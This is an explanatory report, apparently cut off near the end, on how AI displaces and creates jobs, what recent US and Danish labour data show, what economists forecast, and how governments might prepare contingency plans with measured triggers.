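# Planning for AI job disruption that goes badly: what governments and firms can prepare

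## How AI removes and creates jobs, and what a failed transition is

Artificial intelligence (AI) can both remove and create jobs. Programs now write text and code, answer customers and read medical scans, tasks that employers used to pay people to do. The same programs lower the cost of goods and services and make new products possible, which can lead employers to hire. People feared losing work to machines long before AI. In 1811 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed the machines that threatened their trade, and in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of technological unemployment. After each wave of machinery so far, employment has shifted to other kinds of work, often painfully and sometimes over a generation.

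Most government policy on AI and jobs assumes that people who lose work will again find other work. A second assumption, which gets less attention, is that AI will perform as well as the firms and public services adopting it expect. Either assumption could be wrong. Governments and firms can prepare for that, but what they should prepare depends on how AI removes and creates jobs.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

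Economists who study automation usually start by dividing work into tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use the example of a shirt, which requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales, and either people or machines do each of these tasks. A job combines several tasks. Displacement is the loss of work because a machine or program now does the tasks. Whether someone loses their job when a task is automated depends on the other tasks in that job. In India, AI more often takes over selected tasks than entire occupations, according to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026). A job disappears when the remaining tasks are too few or too intermittent to justify a dedicated role.

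A job is a bundle of tasks, and some bundles are harder to split than others. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) write in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks". Where an employer can split off a task at little cost, AI does it alone and the job narrows. If customers then buy little more as the price falls, the employer needs fewer people. Where the tasks depend on one another, AI improves the work but the person stays. Radiology is the standard example, since radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, yet the specialty is now among the best paid and is hiring at record levels, according to a lecture summary from Princeton.

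The effect of automation on workers also depends on which tasks it takes over, and a count of jobs alone would miss the effect on pay. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both used to spend much of their time on simple arithmetic and spotting discrepancies, until computers took over that work. Wages then rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks, according to research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that Harford (2025) reports in *Whose job is safe from AI?*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern. When a machine takes over the expert part of a job, more people can do what remains, so employment can grow while pay falls. When it takes over the routine part, the job demands more skill, so pay rises and fewer people qualify.

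The design of an AI tool also affects what happens to jobs. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, a certified trade with median pay of $79,000 in the United States. The first uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through each repair, so airlines no longer have a reason to pay for the certified skill. The second analyses the mechanic's data, suggests tests and fills in the paperwork, and the mechanic takes on harder repairs. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, work that hardly anyone does yet. Only the third is a clear case of new-task creation, meaning new work that people are hired to do. It is also the only kind that the economists class as unambiguously good for workers, because the second also lets novices compete with experienced mechanics.

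A tool that helps each worker can still reduce the number of workers. AI often raises the output of inexperienced staff the most, and *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes how this can lower a firm's demand for them. If the firm has a limited amount of drafting, summarising and simple coding to do, fewer juniors can finish it.

### The balance between lost and new work

Acemoglu and Restrepo turn this account of tasks into an account of labour demand for the whole economy. They measure labour demand by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers. It equals value added (what the economy produces, net of bought-in inputs) multiplied by the share of that value that goes to labour. Higher output raises the wage bill as long as labour's share holds steady. Automation raises output but also lowers labour's share, because it moves tasks from people to machines, so the wage bill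 can shrink even while the economy produces more. Their results combine into a rough sum:

**growth in labour demand ≈ productivity effect + new-task effect − displacement effect**

In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose there are 100 equal tasks and people do 60 of them. AI takes over three, which cuts labour's share by 5 per cent (3 out of 60). One new task for people then replaces an old one that machines did, which adds back 1.7 per cent. The wage bill now grows only if output rises by more than about 3.3 per cent. A shrinking wage bill can mean fewer jobs, lower pay or both, depending on how people and employers respond.

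The productivity effect comes from cost savings. When a machine does a task far more cheaply than a person, output grows, and so does demand for labour in the tasks people still do. When the machine is only slightly cheaper, the saving is small but the worker still loses the task. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore see "so-so technologies" as a greater threat to jobs than brilliant ones. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced staff, gave customers a worse service and probably saved little. Automation also saves more where labour is scarce and expensive, which may explain why robots appear to have done less harm to workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States.

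The displacement effect depends on how many tasks pass to machines and how much paid work those tasks involved. The new-task effect depends on the invention of tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. The new-task effect has been large over long periods. Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Data scientists, for example, entered the official US list of occupations only in 2018, and by 2024 there were 246,000 of them.

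Job losses and gains need not balance, because different people make the decisions behind them for different reasons. A firm automates when doing so lowers its own costs, whether or not anyone elsewhere is inventing new work. The main argument for expecting a balance is that displacement makes labour cheaper, which gives inventors a reason to find new uses for it. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that this incentive is strong enough for AI. They argue that firms see more profit in automating expertise than in extending it, and that AI developers treat building machines that exceed all human abilities as their field's highest goal.

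The American record contains one period of balance and one without. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate these contributions to the growth of the wage bill per person, in per cent a year:

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| New-task effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Actual growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |

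The columns do not add up exactly, because shifts between industries and changes in relative prices also have small effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate displacement and new tasks indirectly, from movements in each industry's labour share that prices cannot explain. Their method assumes competitive markets, so a loss of workers' bargaining power could look like automation. Even so, the slowdown after 1987 is large, and it came before modern AI.

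For AI, the new-task term is mostly an assumption. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulates an economy in which labour's share of income falls as AI spreads, then settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear, or about 60 per cent if new tasks fully offset automation. The productivity term is also uncertain because someone has to buy the extra output. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which displaced workers spend less, so every firm's revenue falls. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own automation but bears only part of the lost sales, so firms automate more than is good for them as a group, even when they foresee the result. The model is deliberately simple, and it shows how this can happen without estimating how large the effect would be.

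### Why speed matters

The sum above leaves out time. Absorption, the rate at which displaced workers find other jobs, is limited because employers need time to create jobs and people need time to retrain or move.

In an illustrative economy of 100 million workers, AI displaces 6 million people, and 1 million displaced workers a year can find other jobs. If the displacement takes ten years, 600,000 people lose work each year and the economy can absorb them all. If it takes two years, 3 million people lose work each year and only 1 million find jobs. The backlog grows by 2 million a year to 4 million, or 4 per cent of all workers, and then takes four more years to clear. The same number of people are displaced in both cases, but in the faster one they lose 12 million years of work, an average of two years each.

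The example assumes that absorption is fixed and that nobody gives up. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. AI eventually takes over 35 per cent of work tasks on both a slow and a fast path, but going from 10 to 90 per cent of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. On the fast path the queue for retraining lengthens, and each person in it has a lower chance of finishing in any given year. Those who finish enter their new sectors at around the same time, which pushes down wages there. Waiting to retrain is therefore less worthwhile, and more people leave the labour force for disability benefits or early retirement. The share of displaced workers who leave permanently is 8 per cent on the slow path and 26 per cent on the fast one. With half the retraining capacity, the shares are 24 per cent and 45 per cent.

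Each person who joins the queue also slows everyone else in it. At the peak of the slow path, one more displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. Firms have no reason to count this cost when deciding when to automate, so they may automate earlier than is best for society.

A faster transition also brings higher productivity sooner. In Levy Yeyati's calculation, the benefits of the fast path outweigh its losses if AI eventually raises labour productivity by more than 7.2 per cent. That threshold gives some value to the free time of people who stop working, and it rises to 12 per cent if only market output counts. Two illustrative gains, based on OECD projections published in 2024, are 4.1 and 9.4 per cent. The higher one exceeds only the first threshold, and the lower one exceeds neither. The thresholds depend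 heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. If AI ends up taking over 25 per cent of tasks instead of 35, the 7.2 per cent threshold falls to 3.8.

New jobs also tend to appear after existing work is lost. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares a software company that uses AI to answer support requests with an entrepreneur who uses it to build a product. The company already has customers and can cut hours as soon as the tool is good enough. The entrepreneur may have a prototype within days but must still test it, win customers and build a business before hiring anyone. In the paper's simulation, a sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent at once, while the same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only about 0.25 per cent. Both results assume that existing businesses take time to expand; if they could grow at once, total hours would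 not fall. The computing era shows how long job creation can take. By 1998, two decades after the first mass-market personal computers, firms that had entered since 1978 held 42 per cent of US payroll jobs. An early fall in employment is therefore weak evidence that a transition has failed, but the people affected can still spend years without work before new jobs appear.

### Exposure, adoption and displacement

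Exposure, adoption and displacement are different things, though public debate often treats them as one. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Adoption is the actual use of AI in that job. Displacement follows only if the employer then needs less human work.

The usual measure of exposure, introduced by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in 2023, counts a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and averages over the tasks in an occupation. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reviews objections to that average. Two occupations with the same score can fare very differently if a single task that AI cannot do delays all the others in one of them. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones are highly exposed. The figure includes jobs that AI would assist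 as well as those it would replace, so it does not show how many people will lose work. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) likewise states that exposure is "not displacement, realized adoption, or a forecast of wages".

Adoption of AI can lag far behind exposure to it. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while actual use of Claude covered 33 per cent. Legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks slow adoption. Authorising repeat prescriptions, for example, counts as fully exposed, yet Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. The 33 per cent figure understates adoption across the economy because it leaves out competing products. Whether adoption displaces workers depends partly on which tasks an organisation chooses to reassign from people to AI, a decision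 that *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models. The organisation may use the time saved to do more work with the same staff.

AI can displace workers without layoffs. A firm of 1,000 people that loses a tenth of its staff each year through resignations and retirements can shrink by 100 in a year by not replacing them. This hurts applicants, many of them young, and employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is already falling in US payroll data. Anthropic points out that such losses may not show up as unemployment. New entrants have no previous occupation on record, and they may return to study, stay in a job they meant to leave or stop looking. A government that watches only layoff notices and unemployment insurance claims could miss much of the displacement.

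### Two ways a transition can fail

A failed transition is one in which many people stay out of work or much poorer for years, or in which firms and public services lose skills they still need. Each part of this definition corresponds to one of the two assumptions behind current policy.

In the first form, AI works well but displaces workers faster than they find new jobs. The backlog example is a mild case because the backlog clears after six years. It would not clear if displaced workers stopped finding new jobs. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect large, lasting falls in wages and employment if AI comes to outperform people at nearly all tasks, since employers would then give the new tasks to machines as well. Others expect the historical pattern to hold, with hardship during the adjustment and strong wage growth later. The disagreement matters for planning because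 temporary income support can sustain people while they wait for new jobs, but it does much less if those jobs never come.

In the second form, AI performs worse than expected after the staff have gone. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that this risk is much greater when employers use AI to replace people than when they use it to assist them, because an expert can catch an assistant's mistakes, while a replacement has to be almost flawless. Even a very capable model can fall short in a particular workplace because of rare cases that nobody tested or costs that nobody foresaw. By the time this becomes clear, the experienced staff may have retired or moved on, and the juniors who would have succeeded them were never hired. Skills can fade even among people who keep their jobs. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent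 lower after several months of working with it.

In terms of the formula, the second form is the extreme case of a so-so technology. The displacement effect is as large as with a good tool, but the productivity effect is close to zero or negative, so the economy produces no extra income to support the displaced workers. Both forms can happen at the same time, with AI replacing staff successfully in one industry and failing in another.

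### What a contingency plan is

A contingency plan is a set of measures that a government or firm designs, authorises and funds before an event, with a stated condition for starting them. That condition, called the trigger, is a measured level, such as a rate of long-term unemployment, that starts or stops a measure without a new political decision. For example, a law might lengthen unemployment insurance by a fixed number of weeks whenever that rate passes a set level, and shorten it again when the rate falls back below it.

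Unlike a forecast, such a plan does not depend on knowing what will happen, which is an advantage in a field where forecasts have done badly. Anthropic recalls a well-known attempt to identify jobs at risk of moving abroad, which classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable; a decade later most of them still had healthy growth. Planners can ask what the government would do if mass displacement came, without estimating how likely it is. They can test the answer against scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures without probabilities, such as those the OECD has published on AI progress. Planning this way also eases what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks locking in useless measures while waiting for proof leaves people unprotected. Some AI companies already do something similar in their safety policies, committing to specific safeguards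 if a model reaches a specified level of capability.

A contingency plan differs from a general jobs strategy, which runs all the time and uses training programmes, support for new businesses and better schools to bring about the future a government wants. The plan takes effect only when its trigger is met, and it covers a future the government hopes to avoid, including one where the jobs strategy fails. Both include no-regret measures, which are worth their cost in every scenario considered. Better data on hiring is a plausible example, because a government needs it both to run an ordinary jobs policy and to set a reliable trigger.

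## What the data show about lost and new jobs

The latest official US figures show almost no job growth alongside low unemployment. On 4 December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. It also lowered its job estimates for September and October by a total of 78,000. The unemployment rate still fell from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent because people left the workforce, as Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The labour force shrank by 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year.

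The job count comes from a survey of employers, and the unemployment rate from a survey of households. The household survey counts people as unemployed only if they have recently looked for work. If 5 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed, the rate is 5 per cent. If one of the five stops looking, the rate falls to about 4 per cent (4 out of 99), although nobody has found a job. The headline rate does not distinguish people who leave the labour force to retire or return to study from those who give up looking for work.

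Analysts read the November report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because almost everyone who wants a job already has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and pointed out that pay is rising more slowly than prices (3 per cent against 3.7 per cent over the year). Part of the disagreement is about the supply of workers. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes the economist Dean Baker, who notes that net immigration is close to zero, so the country needs fewer new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady. Baker thinks the recent average of 47,000 a month is enough.

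These figures cannot show what AI has done. Employers also face high interest rates and inflation, which CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links to the slowdown. Monthly counts swing widely, from a gain of 165,000 in October, by the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), to a loss of 6,000 in November. A national total can also hide heavy losses in one group or place, as it did when Chinese imports closed factories in parts of the United States after 2000. Researchers look for AI's effects by comparing workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it cannot.

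### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a closely watched Stanford study, uses payroll records to compare employment in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. The economists first published it in August 2025 and revised it in August 2026 with data up to June. The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide occupations into five groups by exposure, using the measure that Eloundou and colleagues introduced, and track employment in each group by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

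The data show no widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the group most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If each set had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed set would now have 89, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 in the other set. News reports quote this 19 per cent gap, but it does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. Many found work in less exposed occupations, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9 per cent. Employment grew in every older age group, and experienced workers show no comparable gap between exposed and less exposed occupations.

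The gap has widened to 19 per cent, from 15 per cent by the same measure in data up to July 2025. The original study's headline figure was 13 per cent, but that came from a regression that also adjusted for events at each firm, so comparing it with the new 19 per cent exaggerates the change.

The decline comes mainly from reduced hiring. Both hiring and departures have fallen across the American labour market since 2022, a pattern economists call "low hire, low fire". Young people in highly exposed jobs have become less likely to leave their employer, and the drop is no smaller than among those in the least exposed jobs, so dismissals cannot explain the gap. Hiring fell more in the exposed occupations. Human resources executives cited by SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, similarly report that AI leads them to merge roles and avoid hiring more than to dismiss people. However, a California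 study of unemployment insurance claims found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs.

Employment also varies with how people use AI in an occupation. The Anthropic Economic Index separates conversations with Claude in which the user hands over a task from those in which the user works through it with the model. Employment of young workers has fallen in occupations where handing over is more common. An increase of one standard deviation in this use is associated with about 10 per cent lower employment at ages 22 to 25, and the difference shrinks steadily with age. Where people mostly work with the model, employment is flat or rising, with a slight gain for workers over 40.

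Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the difference between age groups comes from two kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is written down, and people learn it from courses and manuals. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as learning how to calm an angry client or tell when a set of accounts looks wrong. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, much of which language models can reproduce because they learn from text. To test the idea, the economists score each occupation on both kinds, using its requirements for schooling, experience and on-the-job training. Occupations that rely more on codified knowledge have had slower growth in entry-level employment, and those that rely more on tacit knowledge have had faster employment growth among experienced workers. The evidence is stronger for experienced workers, because only that pattern remains when the economists account for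 the share of graduates in each occupation. The entry-level pattern may partly reflect other troubles that graduates face.

The payroll data show little change in pay, although they cover only base salary, not bonuses, commissions or shares. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real pay grew a little more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, at all ages. Among young new hires, starting pay had no clear link with exposure.

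Graduates as a group have done worse than that suggests. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, compares college majors by their exposure to AI. It reports that initial employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Both findings can be true, because a software firm can keep its starting salary unchanged while hiring fewer people, and those it turns away may earn less elsewhere. This loss matters as much as a pay cut within the occupation for a government planning income support, but a survey of salaries by job would miss it.

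### Doubts about the cause and size of the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. They give three main reasons for caution, each of which affects how a planner should use the 19 per cent figure.

Accounting for education reduces the gap most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as schooling lost during the pandemic. In a regression across occupations, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. In the sample that follows firms from 2021, the same adjustment reduces it from 19 points to 6, which could be chance. The smaller estimates are closer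 to the truth if something other than AI has hurt young graduates, but if AI replaces what colleges teach, accounting for education hides part of AI's effect.

Employment trends in exposed and less exposed occupations also differed before ChatGPT. Desk jobs held up well in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The other 17 came over the following three years and more, whereas a return to normal would have ended once the gain was reversed. The pandemic is therefore a poor explanation for the recent decline, although Morgan Frank and colleagues also found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT appeared.

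The third problem is the sample. ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and the sample has more workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by about 13 points in the ADP data, but by only 2 points, which could be chance, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in one and 21 in the other, but in education, health and public administration the government survey shows exposed young workers doing better. Some of the disagreement comes from changes the Census Bureau made to the survey's population weights. A planner can therefore rely on the payroll data for white-collar services but should not apply the 19 per cent to the whole economy.

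Tests provide little support for several other explanations. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, or use five other measures of AI exposure. It has kept growing long after interest rates peaked. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen most, by about 19 per cent, in the states where people use Claude most. Remote work is harder to rule out. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler find that, in online profiles and job advertisements, accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. The same adjustment does not weaken the link in ADP data, which suggests that the result depends on the data set.

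### Studies that find little or no effect

Other researchers have found almost no effect on jobs. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University published a study of the mix of occupations in the United States over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers found broad stability, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in vulnerable occupations should have shrunk.

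The study with the best information on who uses AI is *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which links surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to the government's monthly records of earnings and hours. Danish workers are among the world's leading users of generative AI, and employers there can hire and dismiss people fairly easily, so effects should show up early. The study compares changes in earnings and hours for workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes for those that did not. It found no difference, and its estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same for intensive users and for early-career jobs, which contradicts the American payroll result.

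In March 2026 the economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic measured occupations' exposure to AI by what people use Claude for at work. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in highly exposed occupations since late 2022, but they found suggestive evidence that hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 into those occupations had slowed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject. The trade publication TechInformed reported that the company corrected the paper on 8 March because a chart of hiring rates had swapped the labels of two groups. Even so, the slowdown in hiring matches the payroll evidence.

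Similar studies of AI exposure can reach conflicting results. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in more exposed occupations and unemployment hardly changed. It also cites Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee, who found in a government household survey that rising exposure went with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours.

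| Study | Data | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls, to June 2026 | Employment by age and exposure | 19% gap at ages 22–25, none for experienced workers |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New US graduates | College majors by exposure | Employment down 5 points, earnings down 13% |
| Brookings (Yale study) | US, 33 months after ChatGPT | Mix of occupations over time | Broad stability |
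| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, two years after ChatGPT | Adopters and non-adopters | No effect above 2% on earnings or hours |
| Anthropic | US, since late 2022 | Unemployment by exposure | No systematic rise, but signs of slower hiring of the young |

The small size of the affected group explains much of the disagreement. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. An 11 per cent fall in employment among those exposed young workers lowers total employment by at most 0.6 per cent over three and a half years. The Yale researchers looked at workers of all ages, and a change that small would barely alter the national mix of occupations. Their result rules out mass displacement up to 2025 but is weak evidence about entry-level hiring.

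The results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. A study of unemployment can find no effect while a study of hiring finds a decline, because hiring that never happens may not show up as unemployment.

The Danish result is harder to reconcile, because it covers early-career jobs directly. Timing may explain part of the difference. The Danish estimates stop about two years after ChatGPT's launch, before AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own became common, while the American gap grew from 15 to 19 per cent in the most recent year alone. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also hide an effect. If firms that have not yet adopted AI hire less because they expect to adopt it, or because they lose business to firms that have, hiring can fall in both groups without a difference appearing between them. Comparisons by exposure to AI can instead overstate its effect,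 because they include everything else that has happened to desk jobs. Danish firms may also have kept and hired young workers where American ones did not. Until someone repeats the Danish study with data from 2026, the most likely reading is that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some American white-collar work by an uncertain amount, and has had little effect on total employment anywhere researchers have looked.

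### New jobs and why they are hard to count

Lost jobs show up as declines in existing job categories, but new work often has no category at first, so it has to be measured differently. The standard study, by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, estimates that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles that people write on its forms. The economists compared editions of this index over eight decades and treated a title as new work when it first appeared.

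The 60 per cent figure covers 78 years, an average gain of about 0.8 percentage points a year. At that pace, about 3 per cent of American workers would now hold titles that did not exist when ChatGPT appeared four years ago. This is only a rough estimate for new work of every kind, because most new titles start with few people and the pace has varied. But it shows that new titles have usually spread slowly compared with how quickly a firm can stop hiring.

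Between 1940 and 1980, most new work appeared in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980 it has appeared mainly in highly paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A displaced office worker may therefore find that the new jobs require a degree or pay much less. Autor and colleagues also found that new job titles appear where inventions make workers' output more valuable or where demand for that output grows, and that they appear more slowly where work is automated. Planners therefore cannot apply a fixed historical rate of job creation to AI, because the rate depends on how far firms use AI to extend what people can do.

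So far the clearest evidence of new work created by AI concerns tasks within existing jobs. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers had added tasks in generating content, overseeing AI and connecting it to the firm's other systems. Workers who adopted chatbots also moved into better-paid occupations where the tools are more useful, but too few did so to raise average earnings. Economists count the added tasks as new-task creation, but statistics offices don't record a new job when, for example, a marketing assistant starts checking text written by a chatbot.

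Jobs created by building data centres are easier to see. American manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November 2026, which Rainey attributes partly to massive investment in AI, and construction firms added 8,000. Without those two industries, the month's loss would have been 27,000 jobs instead of 6,000. These 21,000 jobs cannot all be credited to AI, because the figures classify workers by their employer's industry and do not record why they were hired. An electrician wiring a data centre is counted under construction, as is one wiring a school, while an engineer who installs AI at a bank may be counted under finance or consulting. There is no official monthly count of jobs that exist because of AI, so any total for 2025 or 2026 depends on which jobs the estimator chose to include.

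An industry can add enough jobs to balance a national total without offering much to the people who lost theirs. Data centres need electricians, builders and factory workers, while the declines in the payroll data affect young people in occupations such as software development and customer support. Construction jobs also last only as long as the building work, and a finished data centre needs far fewer people to run it.

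Some of the new work may be in firms that the payroll studies do not cover. The main ADP sample follows firms that were already clients in January 2021, so it leaves out every firm founded since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but few of ADP's clients have under ten employees. Americans are now applying to start businesses at a much higher rate than before the pandemic. New firms eventually did much of the hiring in the computing era, so the payroll studies could be missing a good deal of job creation. Early evidence on start-ups built around AI is less encouraging for young workers, since these firms tend to be smaller and employ more senior people.

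Official lists of occupations lag further behind. The United States last revised its list in 2018, so it cannot yet include any occupation created by generative AI. Statisticians have to count people in such jobs under the nearest older title. Early data will therefore tend to show more loss than creation even if the two are equal. But the lag does not prove that the missing jobs exist, and a government that waits for them to appear in the data may wait several years without learning whether they do.

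### What economists expect

In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of American economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 per cent agreed, after weighting for confidence, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). However, more than half expected AI to reduce the earning potential of large numbers of highly skilled workers, and only 13 per cent disagreed. A plan that covers only unemployment would miss the harm that this panel thought more likely.

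On 9 June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published a survey of 16 economists in *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (Furman, 2026). *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, by Bharat Chandar, a panel member and co-author of the payroll study, gives the results. All the economists expected AI to raise productivity. Five expected a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected net growth; the tally omits one panel member. The five who expected losses were Chandar, Daron Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo and Justin Wolfers, and all five also expected AI to replace workers more than assist them.

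The answers are hard to compare because the question set no date and did not define a net loss. Chandar took the question to be about the share of people in their main working years who have a job or are looking for one, about 50 years from now. Chandar expects that share to fall mainly because people will be rich enough to work less, which would not be a failed transition. The "no change" group probably included people who expected a small change and people who had no idea of its direction. Chandar also warns of a "messy middle" in which slow adjustment causes serious disruption before any long-run gains arrive. A government's contingency plan has to cover that period, which the survey did not ask about.

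Over shorter periods the forecasts are mildly negative. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that 52 per cent of economists on the job site Indeed's panel expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the next year, while 35 per cent expected a net gain. The panel also expected unemployment to rise from 4.2 per cent to about 4.4 per cent by the end of 2026. By November it had fallen to 4.0 per cent because the labour force shrank, so a forecast can be right about weak hiring and still be wrong about the unemployment rate.

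Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and colleagues asked economists for separate forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The labour force participation rate, the share of American adults who have or seek work, was 62.6 per cent in 2025. By 2050 the economists expect it to be 59.2 per cent with slow progress, 57.0 per cent with moderate progress and 55.0 per cent with rapid progress, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. An ageing population would lower the rate even without AI, so the 4.2-point gap between the slow and rapid forecasts is a better guide to AI's effect than the total fall. The economists disagree widely about rapid progress, with the middle 80 per cent of forecasts running from 45.5 to 61.0 per cent, a range much larger than that gap. They regarded rapid progress as unlikely but plausible, according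 to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*.

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Tawil traces the wider debate to two disputes, one about when AI will complete many work tasks reliably and the other about how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs. Data on AI's abilities can help settle only the first. Settling the second requires evidence that is still missing, such as counts of new work and measures of how quickly displaced people find it.

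Acemoglu has long doubted the larger claims about AI, but now expects more disruption than he once did. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that the improvement in AI agents around the turn of the year had surprised him. He still called it unrealistic that AI would do 40 to 50 per cent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a claim attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But he said AI could "definitely" do 10 per cent of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be "huge". Guggenheim's newsletter describes this as a forecast that AI will probably displace 10 per cent of jobs, but Acemoglu was describing what AI could do, which is closer to exposure. Displacement could be smaller if employers are slow to act or find other work for their staff.

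Whether a 10 per cent loss would overwhelm the labour market depends on its timing. In the illustrative economy of 100 million workers, which can absorb 1 million displaced people a year, a 10 per cent loss displaces 10 million people. If that loss is spread evenly over the decade, 1 million people are displaced each year and all of them find other work. If AI displaces nobody for five years and then 2 million people a year, the employment figures would look much as they do now for the first five years, but the backlog would reach 5 million by the end of the decade.

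## The case that governments have no plan, and the case against

In the earlier example, the economy can find new jobs for 1 million displaced workers a year, and AI displaces nobody for five years and then 2 million people a year. A government that acts only when the employment figures worsen may need a year to be sure of the cause and two more to pass a law and set up a programme. By the time the programme opened, 3 million people would be waiting for work, and the backlog would still be growing by 1 million a year.

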